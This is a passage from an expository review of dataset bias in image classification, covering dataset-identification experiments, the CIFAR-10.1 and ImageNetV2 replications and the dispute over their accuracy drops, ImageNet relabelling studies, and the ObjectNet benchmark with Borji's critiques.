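Later datasets are far larger, and their builders hoped to make them more varied. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with YFCC (100 million Flickr images), CC (12 million images from the web) and DataComp (a billion images from a public web archive). They trained a modern network of modest size on a million images from each. It identified the right dataset for 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers, who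 could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

To check whether the network had merely memorised its training images, Liu and He drew three sets at random from YFCC alone, so the sets had no real differences to find. With 10,000 or fewer images per set, the network still reached 100% on the training images, but only about 33% on new ones. With 100,000 per set, training failed. With the real datasets, accuracy on new images rose from 72.4% with 10,000 training images per dataset to 84.7% with a million. The network must therefore have found patterns that many images in a dataset share.

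Those patterns could be differences in content, such as more beaches in one dataset, or faint traces of how a website compressed and resized its files. Liu and He tried to destroy the traces by altering both the training and the test images. Accuracy was 78.1% with strong blur, 75.1% with strong noise and 68.4% when they shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that the network used more than low-level traces. Its internal features were also of some use for recognising objects. A simple classifier built on them scored 27.7% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, compared with 6.7% for one built on the features of an untrained network.

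### Content or image size?

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute that reading. The three datasets differ in typical image size. Resizing every photograph to 224 by 224 pixels for the network leaves different fine patterns in the pixels depending on whether the photograph was shrunk or enlarged. The two researchers argue that these patterns remain after blurring or adding noise and account for most of the high accuracy.

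They generated meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and ran them through three networks trained to name the dataset an image came from. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of these textures to DataComp. When the textures were 640 by 640 pixels, a common size in CC, the networks assigned 49% to 57% of them to CC. Size therefore affects the answer when an image has no content. The networks can use both size and content on a real photograph, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the 84.7% accuracy depends on size.

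In another test, Saleknia and Sabokrou isolated the detail lost in resizing. They shrank each photograph, enlarged it to its original size and took the difference between the result and the original. Networks trained on these differences scored 88% to 89%, slightly higher than networks trained on the photographs. A large photograph loses more detail in this process than a small one, so the differences probably reveal the original size very clearly. But they also contain the outlines of objects, which can help identify the dataset too. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) reached 73.2% using only object outlines drawn by a segmentation program.

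Saleknia and Sabokrou propose a measure of content that does not involve training on dataset names:

1. Run each photograph through DINOv2, a network whose training, without labels, pushed it to describe differently cropped and recoloured versions of an image in the same way. The result is a long list of numbers.
2. Reduce each list to 20 numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar images close together.
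3. Divide the images into three groups with k-means, which places three centres, assigns each image to the nearest one and moves the centres until the groups settle.
4. Match the groups to the three datasets in whichever way gives the highest accuracy.

The clustering method's accuracy was 46.95%. A classifier trained with dataset names on the same DINOv2 descriptions scored 66.91%, and retraining part of DINOv2 as well raised this to 85.67%. The clustering method can find groups when they are distinct, since it recovered the ten classes of small pictures in CIFAR-10 with 81.8% accuracy. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the datasets differ much less in content than the accuracy of supervised classifiers suggests.

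The low score is weaker evidence than it looks, because k-means finds the largest divisions among the images, and these need not follow the datasets. Suppose one collection contains dogs and buses and another contains cats and trams. With two groups, k-means would probably separate animals from vehicles. Half of each group would come from each collection, so the accuracy would be 50%, even though anyone could always tell the collection from the content. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried up to ten groups, and the match with the datasets hardly improved, but ten is few for web images with thousands of subjects.

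A similar problem affects their check on image size. They used a super-resolution program to make sharper, enlarged copies of DataComp images, then tried to separate the copies from the originals. Clustering scored 50.01%, about the same as guessing, while a classifier trained on the same descriptions scored 76.61%. This does show that clustering ignored the change in resolution. But clustering scores 50% whenever each copy falls into the same group as its original, and it could also miss an equally small difference in content.

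Zeng and colleagues tested the role of content more directly by using a captioning model to describe each photograph and training a classifier on the text alone. It named the right dataset for 63.8% of one-sentence captions and 66.1% of longer ones, compared with 82.0% for a network trained on the photographs. Using only a list of the objects in each picture gave about 52%. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and people, DataComp has many products and graphics on plain backgrounds, and CC has some of each. Saleknia and Sabokrou found similar themes among the images that their clustering placed correctly. Low resolution may affect captions and object lists a little, but landscapes and product pictures plainly differ in content. So the 84.7% reflects both content and traces of processing, but none of these experiments measures how much each contributes.

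### Does a recognisable difference lower accuracy?

A classifier's ability to tell which dataset a photograph came from does not mean that other models will fail on the new dataset. If every image in a new test set had a tiny mark in one corner, a dataset classifier could be right every time, but a car recogniser that ignores the corner would give the same answers as it would without the mark.

Failure at naming it would be more informative. Let *a* be the accuracy of the best possible classifier at telling two equally large collections apart. If the same rule links images to labels in both, then for any model:

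difference in accuracy between the collections ≤ 2*a* − 1

If *a* is 50%, a model's accuracy is the same on both sets, and if *a* is 55%, it differs by at most 10 points. In practice, nobody knows whether a particular network is the best possible classifier, so its failure to tell the sets apart suggests that the difference is small but doesn't prove it. A high *a* is compatible with both small and large differences. Liu and He trained a network to tell ImageNet's own validation images from those that Recht and colleagues collected to match them, and it was right 81.8% of the time. Even if no classifier could do better, another model's accuracy on the two sets could differ by anything from zero to 63.6 points.

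Networks trained on easily recognised datasets often do badly on other datasets. Liu and He trained networks without labels on each of six datasets and measured the training objective's error on the others. Their dataset classifier often confused DataComp with LAION, which was collected from the same web archive. The two were also nearly interchangeable for training. On LAION images, the error was 1.779 after training on LAION, 1.801 after training on DataComp and 2.764 after training on the more distinctive YFCC.

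But *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* provides a counterexample. It compares ETH80, whose cars are toys, with MSRCORID, which has real ones. Using image features from a network trained on ImageNet, a simple classifier told the two datasets apart almost without error. Recognisers built on the same features had these average precisions:

| Object | Trained on | Tested on ETH80 | Tested on MSRCORID |
|---|---|---|---|
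| Car | ETH80 | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Car | MSRCORID | 93.8% | 99.7% |
| Cow | ETH80 | 90.1% | 5.3% |
| Cow | MSRCORID | 10.4% | 97.7% |

The car recognisers lost fewer than ten points when tested on the other dataset, while the cow recognisers became almost useless. The paper's explanation is that cows vary more in shape. The non-cow images also differed between the datasets. When the non-cow images in the test came from the training dataset, the recogniser trained on MSRCORID found ETH80's cows with an average precision of 47.4% instead of 10.4%. Each test had only 18 cows, but over ten repetitions the contrast with cars is too large to be chance.

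A difference between datasets matters if a model relies on it. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Using the numbers from some encoders, a simple classifier was more than 80% accurate at identifying which of six levels of JPEG compression an image had. The team then classified photographs by finding the most similar labelled examples. Accuracy usually fell only slightly when all the examples had a different compression level from the test photograph. For some encoders, it fell much further when only examples of the wrong classes shared the photograph's compression level. Noyan's eight background pixels were a problem because they also predicted the disease, not just the collection. A network that can identify which hospital an X-ray came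 from may still diagnose well if the hospital doesn't affect its diagnosis.

Cameras can have the same effect. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. They then gave each encoder a photo from one camera and used it to find the matching photo from the other. An encoder that was right almost every time could drop below 85% when all the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the first photo.

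Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, show how training creates this reliance. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings, then trained networks on versions of ImageNet in which they varied the share of images compressed with their class's setting. As the share rose, accuracy improved on test images compressed by the same rule. Accuracy on the original test images did not noticeably fall when the share was small, but it did when the share was large. A test set split at random from the compressed collection would have shown only the improvement.

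Stojnić and colleagues also added a layer to pretrained encoders and trained the layer to remove information about compression. This often raised accuracy on altered versions of ImageNet, such as sketches of the same kinds of object. The encoders most sensitive to compression traces improved the most, while DINOv2, which was less sensitive, sometimes did worse.

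## ImageNet and CIFAR-10 rebuilt by the original recipe

The collections compared so far came from groups with different aims, so a drop in accuracy between them is not very surprising. A stricter test is to gather new images from the same source and under the same instructions as the old ones. Recht and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most widely used benchmarks for image classifiers. Every model they tested did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and, for neural networks, 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Another team later argued that most of the ImageNet drop came from a statistical flaw in the selection of the new images.

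### Building CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 10,000 of which form the test set. Each image belongs to one of ten classes, such as airplane, cat or truck. Its builders took the images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million images grouped by the search terms used to find them. They paid students to pick out suitable images, then checked the students' choices.

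Every CIFAR-10 picture has an exact copy in Tiny Images, so Recht and colleagues could look up the search word for each one. They needed these words because the mix of pictures within a class can be odd. The most common search word in the airplane class, for example, is "stealth bomber". They took the 25 most common words for each class and gave each word nearly the same share of the new test set as it had of the old one. One team member took the role of the students who had labeled the original dataset. Following the 2009 instruction sheet, this person looked through the CIFAR-10 pictures for each word and picked about 9,000 similar ones from the rest of Tiny Images. A second member took the role of the original researchers and removed unclear pictures. After near-copies were also removed, the new test set, called CIFAR-10.1, had 2,000 images. The team ran no classifier on the images until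 the set was complete, so no model could influence the selection.

The standard version of ImageNet has 1.2 million training images and 1,000 classes. Its organisers never released the labels of the official test set, so most papers report accuracy on the 50,000 validation images instead. Those are the images that the team set out to match, and they serve as the original test set in what follows. Nearly all of them came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The procedure was:

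1. Search Flickr for the names of each class, among photographs uploaded in the year after ImageNet's release in July 2012, or two years if one gave too few. Sort the results by date, because Flickr's relevance ranking might itself depend on models trained on ImageNet. This gave 208,145 candidates.
2. Show the candidates to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker sees a grid of 48 images and a definition of one class, and ticks every image that contains an example. Mix some original test images into each grid.
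3. Calculate each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who ticked it for its class. At least ten workers see each image.
4. For each class, find how the original images are spread over five bands of selection frequency, and draw ten new images spread in the same way.
5. Inspect every chosen image, replace those with wrong labels and near-copies of other images, and repeat until nothing changes.

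An image that seven out of ten workers tick has a selection frequency of 0.7. Images of African elephants usually score between 0.8 and 1. Images of nails score much lower, because many workers thought the class meant fingernails.

The result was a set of 10,000 images called ImageNetV2. The last step, inspecting the images, took 33 rounds and involved some judgement. In one round, for example, the team found that about half of the great white shark images showed museum models or statues, which were less common in the original, so they replaced some of them. A standard network's score on the new set rose by about four points over the rounds, so the inspection did not cause the drop in accuracy.

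### The drops and some failed explanations

The team tested 34 models on CIFAR-10.1 and 67 on ImageNetV2, including some that predate deep networks. These are typical results:

| Test | Model | Original | New | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (the best model) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 |
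| ImageNet | PNASNet-Large (the best model) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Papers on ImageNet also report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. PNASNet-Large's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. The best entry in the 2013 ImageNet competition had scored 89% on the original images, so Recht and colleagues describe the drop as a loss of about five years of progress.

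The researchers tested several explanations for the lower scores on new images using CIFAR-10, where training takes little compute. About 8% of the original test images were near-copies of training images, and models classify almost all of those correctly. If a model scores 93% overall and 100% on the near-copies, its accuracy *a* on the rest satisfies 0.93 = 0.92*a* + 0.08, so *a* is 92.4% and the near-copies add only 0.6 points. Adjusting a network's training settings to suit the new images raised its score on them only from 85.3% to 85.8%.

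The new images also did not seem harder for people. Nine graduate students labelled the images that models most often got wrong, about 5% of each test set, without knowing which set each image came from. On average, they scored 0.8 points higher on the new images. Only 115 of the labelled images came from the new set, so the comparison is rough.

The team also trained networks to tell old CIFAR-10 test images from new ones, and the best was right only 53.1% of the time. The two sets could still differ enough to explain the drop in accuracy. By the inequality in the previous section, a change of distribution can lower a model's accuracy by 8.3 points if the best possible classifier could tell the sets apart 54% of the time. For a drop of 15.4 points, it would have to be right at least 58% of the time. The team's networks were trained on only 3,200 images and could easily have missed a difference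 of that size.

### Had researchers overfitted the old test sets?

Researchers had been choosing models by their scores on these two test sets for about a decade, so adaptive overfitting was an obvious suspect. Recht and colleagues looked for it by fitting a straight line to the old and new accuracies of all their models:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

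On CIFAR-10, a model that scores 90% on the original test set should score about 79% on the new one, and a model that scores 95% should score about 88%. A five-point gain on the old images thus corresponds to a gain of more than eight points on the new ones. Adaptive overfitting would push the slope of new accuracy against original accuracy below 1, because gains that came from fitting the old images would not carry over. The 95% confidence intervals for the slope are entirely above 1, at 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet.

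This argument assumes that the higher-scoring models, which are mostly the later ones, had adapted more to the test set. It is also stronger evidence against severe overfitting than against mild overfitting. A perfect classifier would lose no accuracy on harder images, so when scores are close to 100%, harder images alone push the slope above 1. The best CIFAR-10 model lost the fewest points, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weakest model's error rate slightly less than doubled. A little overfitting could have reduced a slope that would otherwise have been steeper.

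Inflation that is the same for every model does not change the slope. If early tuning added five points to all scores on the old test set, and all later progress was genuine, the line would have a slope of 1 and lie five points lower. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Testing for it would require images from the original collection effort that nobody had used for years, and they knew of none.

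In another experiment, they mixed the CIFAR-10 test images with four fifths of the training images, trained three networks on the mixture and tested them on the remaining fifth. If researchers had fitted their designs to the 10,000 images in the test set, the networks should have done worse on images that had never been used for testing. Over five divisions of the images, their scores ranged from 0.1 points lower to 0.8 points higher than on the original test set. This too is evidence against constant inflation, but it is not conclusive, because researchers also choose designs that fit the training images well.

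Recht and colleagues offer two possible reasons why there was so little overfitting. Researchers may learn too little from each test score to exploit the test set's peculiarities, or the networks they try may be so alike that there are few distinct models to choose between. The experiments don't favour either explanation.

### Three versions of ImageNetV2

Because a change of distribution seemed the most likely cause of the lower scores, the team tested how much the scores depended on which images were chosen from the candidate pool. They made two more versions of ImageNetV2 from the same Flickr photographs and checked the labels in all three by hand. MatchedFrequency is the version described above. Threshold0.7 contains ten images per class with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and TopImages contains the ten images per class with the highest selection frequency.

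| Version | Average change in accuracy (points) | Average change in top-5 accuracy (points) | Average selection frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopImages | +2.1 | +1.8 | 0.93 |
| Threshold0.7 | −3.2 | −1.2 | 0.85 |
| MatchedFrequency | −11.8 | −8.2 | 0.73 |

So a team that followed the same recipe but kept the most readily accepted images would have reported that ImageNet models do slightly better on new photographs. The accuracy difference of about 14 points between the top and bottom rows is as large as the spread among nearly all the networks developed after AlexNet.

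Judged by selection frequency, however, the MatchedFrequency images were slightly easier than the original test images, which averaged 0.71 in the same grids. Accuracy on the MatchedFrequency images was still almost 12 points lower. Recht and colleagues concluded that models are very sensitive to small differences in how people annotate images, and that the new images were harder in some way they could not identify.

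### Noise in the selection frequencies

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues gave a different explanation in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). Ten workers provide only a rough estimate of how often people in general would accept an image. Matching old and new images on this estimate therefore leaves a difference in their true acceptance rates, even when the estimates are equal.

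They illustrate this with coins. Suppose that the coins in pile A always land heads and the coins in pile B are fair. To find coins in pile B that match those in pile A, you flip every coin ten times and keep the coins from pile B that land heads every time, about one in a thousand. Judged by those ten flips, the coins you kept are identical to those in pile A. But they are still fair, and if you flip them again, about half will land tails.

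Chance affects how many workers tick an image, so a mediocre image can sometimes get a high score. The Flickr pool contained many poor images, while ImageNet's builders had already removed most of the poor ones from the original set. Among images ticked by eight out of ten workers, those from the pool are therefore more likely than the originals to be mediocre images that scored well by chance.

Engstrom and colleagues calculated the size of the effect in a simplified model. An image's true selection frequency, *s*, is the share of an unlimited number of workers who would tick it. They assumed that *s* follows a beta distribution, one of a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters *α* and *β* in the pool and *α* + 1 and *β* in the original set. With *α* = *β* = 2, the pool's distribution is symmetrical and peaks at 0.5, while values in the original set tend to be higher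 and average 0.6.

If *s* were known exactly, matching the two sets would mean admitting each pool image with a probability proportional to *s*. With only *n* workers per image, the average probability turns out to be proportional to *ns* + *α*. The added *α* is the same for every image, good or bad, so it lets in a random sample of the pool. The new set is then a mixture:

new set = *n*/(*n* + *α* + *β*) × original distribution + (*α* + *β*)/(*n* + *α* + *β*) × pool distribution

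With *α* = *β* = 2 and ten workers, the second share is 4/14, so 29% of the new set is distributed as if nobody had filtered it. The true selection frequency of the new set averages 57% instead of 60%, but the ten workers' ticks would average exactly 60%, so the team would see a perfect match. With 40 workers per image, the unfiltered share would fall to 9%. The real distributions have other shapes, so the 29% is only an illustration.

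To measure the effect in ImageNetV2, Engstrom and colleagues showed the original and new images together to a new group of workers, with 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. The new images had been two points ahead in the first measurement, at 73% against 71%, but were now 4.5 points behind, as the coin argument predicts. Both sets scored higher than before, probably because this team accepted only workers with a good record and changed several other details. The workers couldn't tell which set an image came from, so these changes should have affected both sets about equally.

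The flaw also shows up in the 2019 team's own data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers' ticks per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from about 12 points to about 14, as expected if noise contributes to it. In another test, they chose images using five workers' ticks and checked the choice using the remaining workers' ticks. The chosen images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the first group, the same as the original images, but only 0.69 in the second. They also used spare ticks to remove the images workers ticked least often from the pool before matching. This should have made no difference if matching worked properly, but it raised accuracy on the resulting test set by about three points.

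### How much of the drop remains

Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how models would have scored on new images with the same true selection frequencies as the originals, by giving more weight to the new images that workers accepted more often. Using the uncorrected frequencies from 40 workers, the average drop shrank from 11.7 to 5.7 points. But even 40 workers give a noisy estimate, so some bias remained. A standard correction, which leaves out one worker at a time and extrapolates to an unlimited number, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A third method fitted smooth curves to the true frequencies behind the noisy counts and to the accuracy at each true frequency. Their final estimate, from this method, was a drop of 3.6 ± 1.5 points, compared with the original 11.7 ± 1.0.

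The first step is the most reliable because it needs no model of the noise, and it already accounts for half of the drop. The figure of 3.6 depends more on the fitted curves, although the team found that it changed little when they made the curves more or less flexible. They also list two effects they did not model. Some workers are stricter than others regardless of the image, which adds to the noise. The original images also passed two rounds of human judgement, one when ImageNet's builders chose them and another in the later measurements, while the new images passed only one. Both effects would tend to make the new images harder than they appear, so a full correction might shrink the drop further.

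Both teams found that models do worse on images that people accept less readily, and neither disputes the low scores on ImageNetV2. They disagree about how well models would have scored on a faithful copy of the original test set. If the correction is right, a ResNet-152 that scores 78% on ImageNet would score about 74% or 75% on equally clear new photographs, rather than 67%.

The correction also weakens one argument against overfitting, but doesn't reverse it. It lowers the same team's estimate of the slope of new accuracy against old from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. A gain on the old images still comes with a gain of about the same size on the new ones, but there is no longer clear evidence that the new gain is larger, and given the error range it could be slightly smaller.

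Nobody calculated selection frequencies for CIFAR-10.1, so this correction does not apply to the CIFAR-10 drop, and ResNet-110's loss remains 8.3 points. But the new pictures came from what the original students had left behind, which could have made them harder in a similar way. Recht and colleagues kept the set small to limit this risk, and they ran short of good candidates for only one search term, "alley cat".

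### Wrong and incomplete labels

Selection frequency also doesn't measure whether another of the 1,000 labels would have been better, or whether several were equally good. The workers saw one class at a time and decided only whether each image contained an example of it.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, started from the images instead. Seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 images and marked every object from the 1,000 classes that stands out at first sight. The team found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, which appears to include the 3.8% of images that show none of the classes. A third of the images have more than one valid label. One picture labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. Another, labelled "Saharan horned viper", shows a sidewinder, a similar snake from another continent. The team confirmed this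 by tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah.

How many labels count as wrong depends heavily on who does the relabelling. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabelled the whole set in 2020 under the name ReaL. Members of both teams in the ImageNetV2 dispute relabelled parts of it in the same year. Volkov and colleagues scored current models on all of these labels, counting an answer as correct if it matched any valid label and leaving out images without one:

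| Labels | Images scored | Original label rejected | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReaL | 46,837 | 9.7% | 91.4% | 77.5% |
| Members of the Recht team | 19,549 | 2.3% | 96.3% | 78.2% |
| Members of the Engstrom team | 9,684 | 15.3% | 84.7% | 73.9% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 48,114 | 8.6% | 91.4% | 77.6% |

EVA-02 is a classifier trained on ImageNet, and GPT-5.4 is a language model that also accepts images. EVA-02's score varies by almost 12 points, as much as the whole drop on ImageNetV2, and the choice of images explains hardly any of this. On each of the three earlier groups of images, EVA-02 scores between 90.7% and 90.8% with the original labels and between 91.0% and 91.4% with the newest ones. The sets of labels differ in how strict the annotators were and how many labels they accepted per image.

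Relabelling also changes the comparison between kinds of model. These are the scores on the images with at least one valid label, and on the 2,763 images for which the annotators replaced the old label with a single different one:

| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | Where one new label replaced the old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |
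| EfficientNetV2 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 87.1% | 88.2% | 36.7% |
| SigLIP2-g | Trained on images with text | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | Language model with image input | 71.0% | 77.0% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Language model with image input | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |

The models that learned from ImageNet's labels gain least from the corrections and do worst where the old label was wrong. One likely reason is that they also learned the labeling mistakes. If two kinds of snake are mixed up the same way in the training and test labels, a model that repeats the mistake is marked correct. In the published counts, there are 4,150 images whose new labels exclude the old one but include some other class. EVA-02's overall score with the original labels is so high that it must have given the rejected label on at least 1,370 of these images, or about a third. Some of these answers may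 come from confusing similar-looking classes, which a model could do without having learned it from bad labels.

That credit adds nearly three points to EVA-02's score on the original test set. The model would not get it on a new test set with correct labels, so shared labelling mistakes could explain part of the 3.6 points that Engstrom and colleagues left unexplained. This is only a possibility, because EVA-02 is newer than the models in their study and nobody has done the same calculation for those models.

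The language models' advantage on corrected images may be exaggerated, because annotators could see suggestions from other models while they worked. In a final round of checking, still under way when the results came out, the suggestions came from language models, and unsure annotators may have leaned towards them. But model suggestions also helped annotators correct their own labels. In an earlier relabelling of 625 classes, reported in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had annotators re-examine images where GPT-4o had disagreed with them, without telling them which answer was the model's. In about half of the cases with a single label, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own, so even careful people had evidently made many mistakes on the difficult images.

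Kisel and colleagues report larger gains from relabelling than the later study does, up to 10.8 points for PaliGemma 2 and 6.0 for GPT-4o, though EVA-02 lost 0.1. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable. Kisel and colleagues count every answer as correct when an image has no valid label, which raises PaliGemma 2's new score by 2.3 points and GPT-4o's by 0.8. They also leave out most of the wildlife classes that only an expert can tell apart.

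ImageNetV2 probably has label problems too, even though its builders inspected every image. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of its 10,000 labels are wrong. They based this estimate on images for which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g predicted the same label, without relabeling the images themselves. The shared prediction differs from the corrected labels on 4.7% of such images in the original test set, and from the existing labels on 11.2% in ImageNetV2. They attribute the difference to wrong labels.

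This may not be a minimum. If the ImageNetV2 images are harder, the two models will more often make the same mistake, and the method counts each shared mistake as a wrong label. The corrected labels also allow several answers per image, while ImageNetV2 allows only one. When both models name a second object that is in the picture, the method counts a wrong label on ImageNetV2 but not on the original set. The 436 therefore probably include incomplete labels and some model errors. Testing whether wrong labels contributed to the drop in accuracy would require relabeling ImageNetV2 by the same rules as the original set and scoring the models on both.

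## Household objects photographed by other people

ImageNetV2 followed ImageNet's collection method as closely as possible, while *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) deliberately changed it. Photos on Flickr tend to show a chair upright, in a room where chairs belong, so a classifier trained on them can rely on the room and the pose to identify the chair. Barbu and colleagues therefore paid people to photograph objects at home in randomly chosen positions. Classifiers trained on ImageNet lost 40 to 45 points of accuracy on these photographs.

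### How workers took the photographs

The team recruited 5,982 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each photograph took about a minute and a half:

1. The worker chooses an object from a list of ten, or asks for ten others. Objects that already have many photographs appear less often, which keeps the classes similar in size.
2. The app describes the object in a few words. It almost never shows a picture, because a picture might lead everyone to choose the same kind of teapot.
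3. The program assigns a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), a camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations, all at random.
4. An animation shows a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning into the required position. The app then draws the box over the camera view, and the worker poses the object to match it.

The team collected 95,824 photographs and rejected about 48% of them. In 23%, the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object, and another 20% came from places where many workers shared the same backgrounds. Reviewers rejected only clear violations, so photographs that are hard to recognise stayed in. The remaining 50,000 cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. Every object is something a person can safely pick up and turn, so the set has no beds, fire alarms or plants.

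Assigning rooms and poses at random makes them nearly independent of the object's label, so a classifier gains almost nothing by associating teapots with kitchens. It also makes the photographs unrepresentative of ordinary homes, where teapots rarely lie upside down in bedrooms. ObjectNet therefore measures how much a classifier depends on usual surroundings and poses, not how accurate it would be in a typical home.

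### The ban on training and the red border

Barbu and colleagues published no training set with ObjectNet because training images gathered in the same way would share regularities with the test images that people cannot see but a large network can use. The licence also forbids adjusting a model's parameters on the ObjectNet images. Each image has a red border one pixel wide, which evaluators remove just before testing, so anyone who finds such a border in a training collection knows that the collection contains a test image. The team took these precautions knowing that a popular collection of bird photographs had turned out to overlap with ImageNet.

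Barbu and colleagues once broke their own rule against training on ObjectNet to see how much it would help. They retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-152 network on some of the photographs. Accuracy on the 113 shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with 8 photographs per class, to 45% with 16 and to 50% with 64. In earlier research on eleven other datasets, eight images per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points. They conclude that ObjectNet is hard because of its random positions rather than a peculiarity that a network could learn quickly.

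The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A new last layer can only recombine what the fixed layers already compute, so a network trained on such photographs from the start might do much better. The other eleven datasets are also a poor comparison, because their gains seem to start from a single image per class, whereas ResNet-152 had already learned the shared classes from ImageNet.

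### How much each condition matters

The team tested six networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5 (2018). The drop of 40 to 45 points is relative to each network's accuracy on the same 113 ImageNet classes, so a different choice of classes cannot explain it. In a preliminary test, seven people named the objects in the photographs correctly about 95% of the time.

To find the causes of the drop, Barbu and colleagues broke down ResNet-152's accuracy by condition. For each class, they ranked the four rooms from best to worst, then averaged the results over the classes. They did the same for rotation and camera angle. The gap between best and worst was about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations, and 15 for camera angles. They add that keeping only the better conditions mostly returns accuracy to the ImageNet level.

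This procedure exaggerates the effects, because it ranks the conditions and measures them on the same photographs. Each shared class has about 164 photographs, or 41 per room. Even if the room made no difference, a class with 29% accuracy would show an expected gap of about 15 points between its best and worst rooms by chance, and about 10 points between the best and worst of three camera angles. These chance gaps are smaller for classes that the network nearly always gets right or wrong, so luck probably does not explain everything, but it could explain most of the reported effect of the room. Ranking the conditions on half of the photographs and measuring them on the other half would remove the bias. The overall drop in accuracy does not depend on this breakdown.

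### Borji's objection

Many ObjectNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier that returns one label may name the wrong one. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, calls this a major flaw because the networks had learned from ImageNet pictures that mostly show a single object. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and gave six networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on the full photographs. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%.

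Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, also reports that cropping recovered only 10 to 15 points of the original drop. This figure is smaller than the gain within Borji's own code because it compares Borji's scores on cropped photographs with the ObjectNet team's published scores on full ones. The team's code was not available, and Borji's code gave lower scores on full photographs than the team had published. Borji suggests that the team may have used altered copies of each test image to improve its scores. Suppose a network scores 30% on full photographs in the published results, while in Borji's code it scores 17% on full photographs and 42% on cropped ones. Cropping then gains 25 points within Borji's code but only 12 over the published score. The larger figure is the better estimate of the effect of cropping, because nothing else differs between the two scores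 being compared.

Subtracting 10 to 15 points from the published drop leaves a gap of roughly 25 to 35 points. Borji estimates that at least 15 points would remain if cropping raised the scores from the team's code as much as it raised those from Borji's. That is a guess, since a network that starts with a higher score may improve less. Borji agrees with the team that the networks do badly on ObjectNet.

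The true gap may be wider than these figures suggest, for three reasons. Someone who knew the right answer drew each box, and a phone app would not have that help. The ImageNet scores come from uncropped pictures, and cropping might raise them too, since about a third of ImageNet's test images have more than one valid label. The drop was also just as large in top-5 accuracy, which allows five guesses and so is more forgiving of cluttered pictures, though Borji replies that all five guesses may name other objects in the picture.

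Some of the models' errors come from flaws in the test set. While drawing boxes around the objects, Borji found wrong labels, objects almost hidden by the hand holding them and pictures that people could hardly recognise.

Another way to meet the objection is to test object detectors, which locate objects within a photograph. Borji (2022), in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, ran two detectors on 5,875 ObjectNet photographs from 29 classes. Their average precision fell from 51.2% and 49.1% on COCO, the dataset they were trained on, to 23.9% and 20.3% on ObjectNet. So the drop is not limited to single-label classifiers. The ObjectNet scores may be too low, however, because Borji labelled only one object in each photograph. If a detector also correctly found a television behind the labelled cup, that would probably have counted as a false alarm.

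### Photographs taken by blind people

ObjectNet's workers took photographs for a test, whereas *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) uses photographs that blind people took with their phones and sent to sighted helpers to learn what was in front of them.

Bafghi and Gurari started from 39,189 such pictures, each with five captions from earlier research. They kept the 15,567 for which at least two captions mentioned a suitable ImageNet class. Three workers then marked the objects in each picture, and a label counted if two workers agreed. The finished set, VizWiz-Classification, has 8,900 photographs and 200 classes. A picture can have up to five labels, and a classifier is right if it names any of them, so Borji's objection applies much less here.

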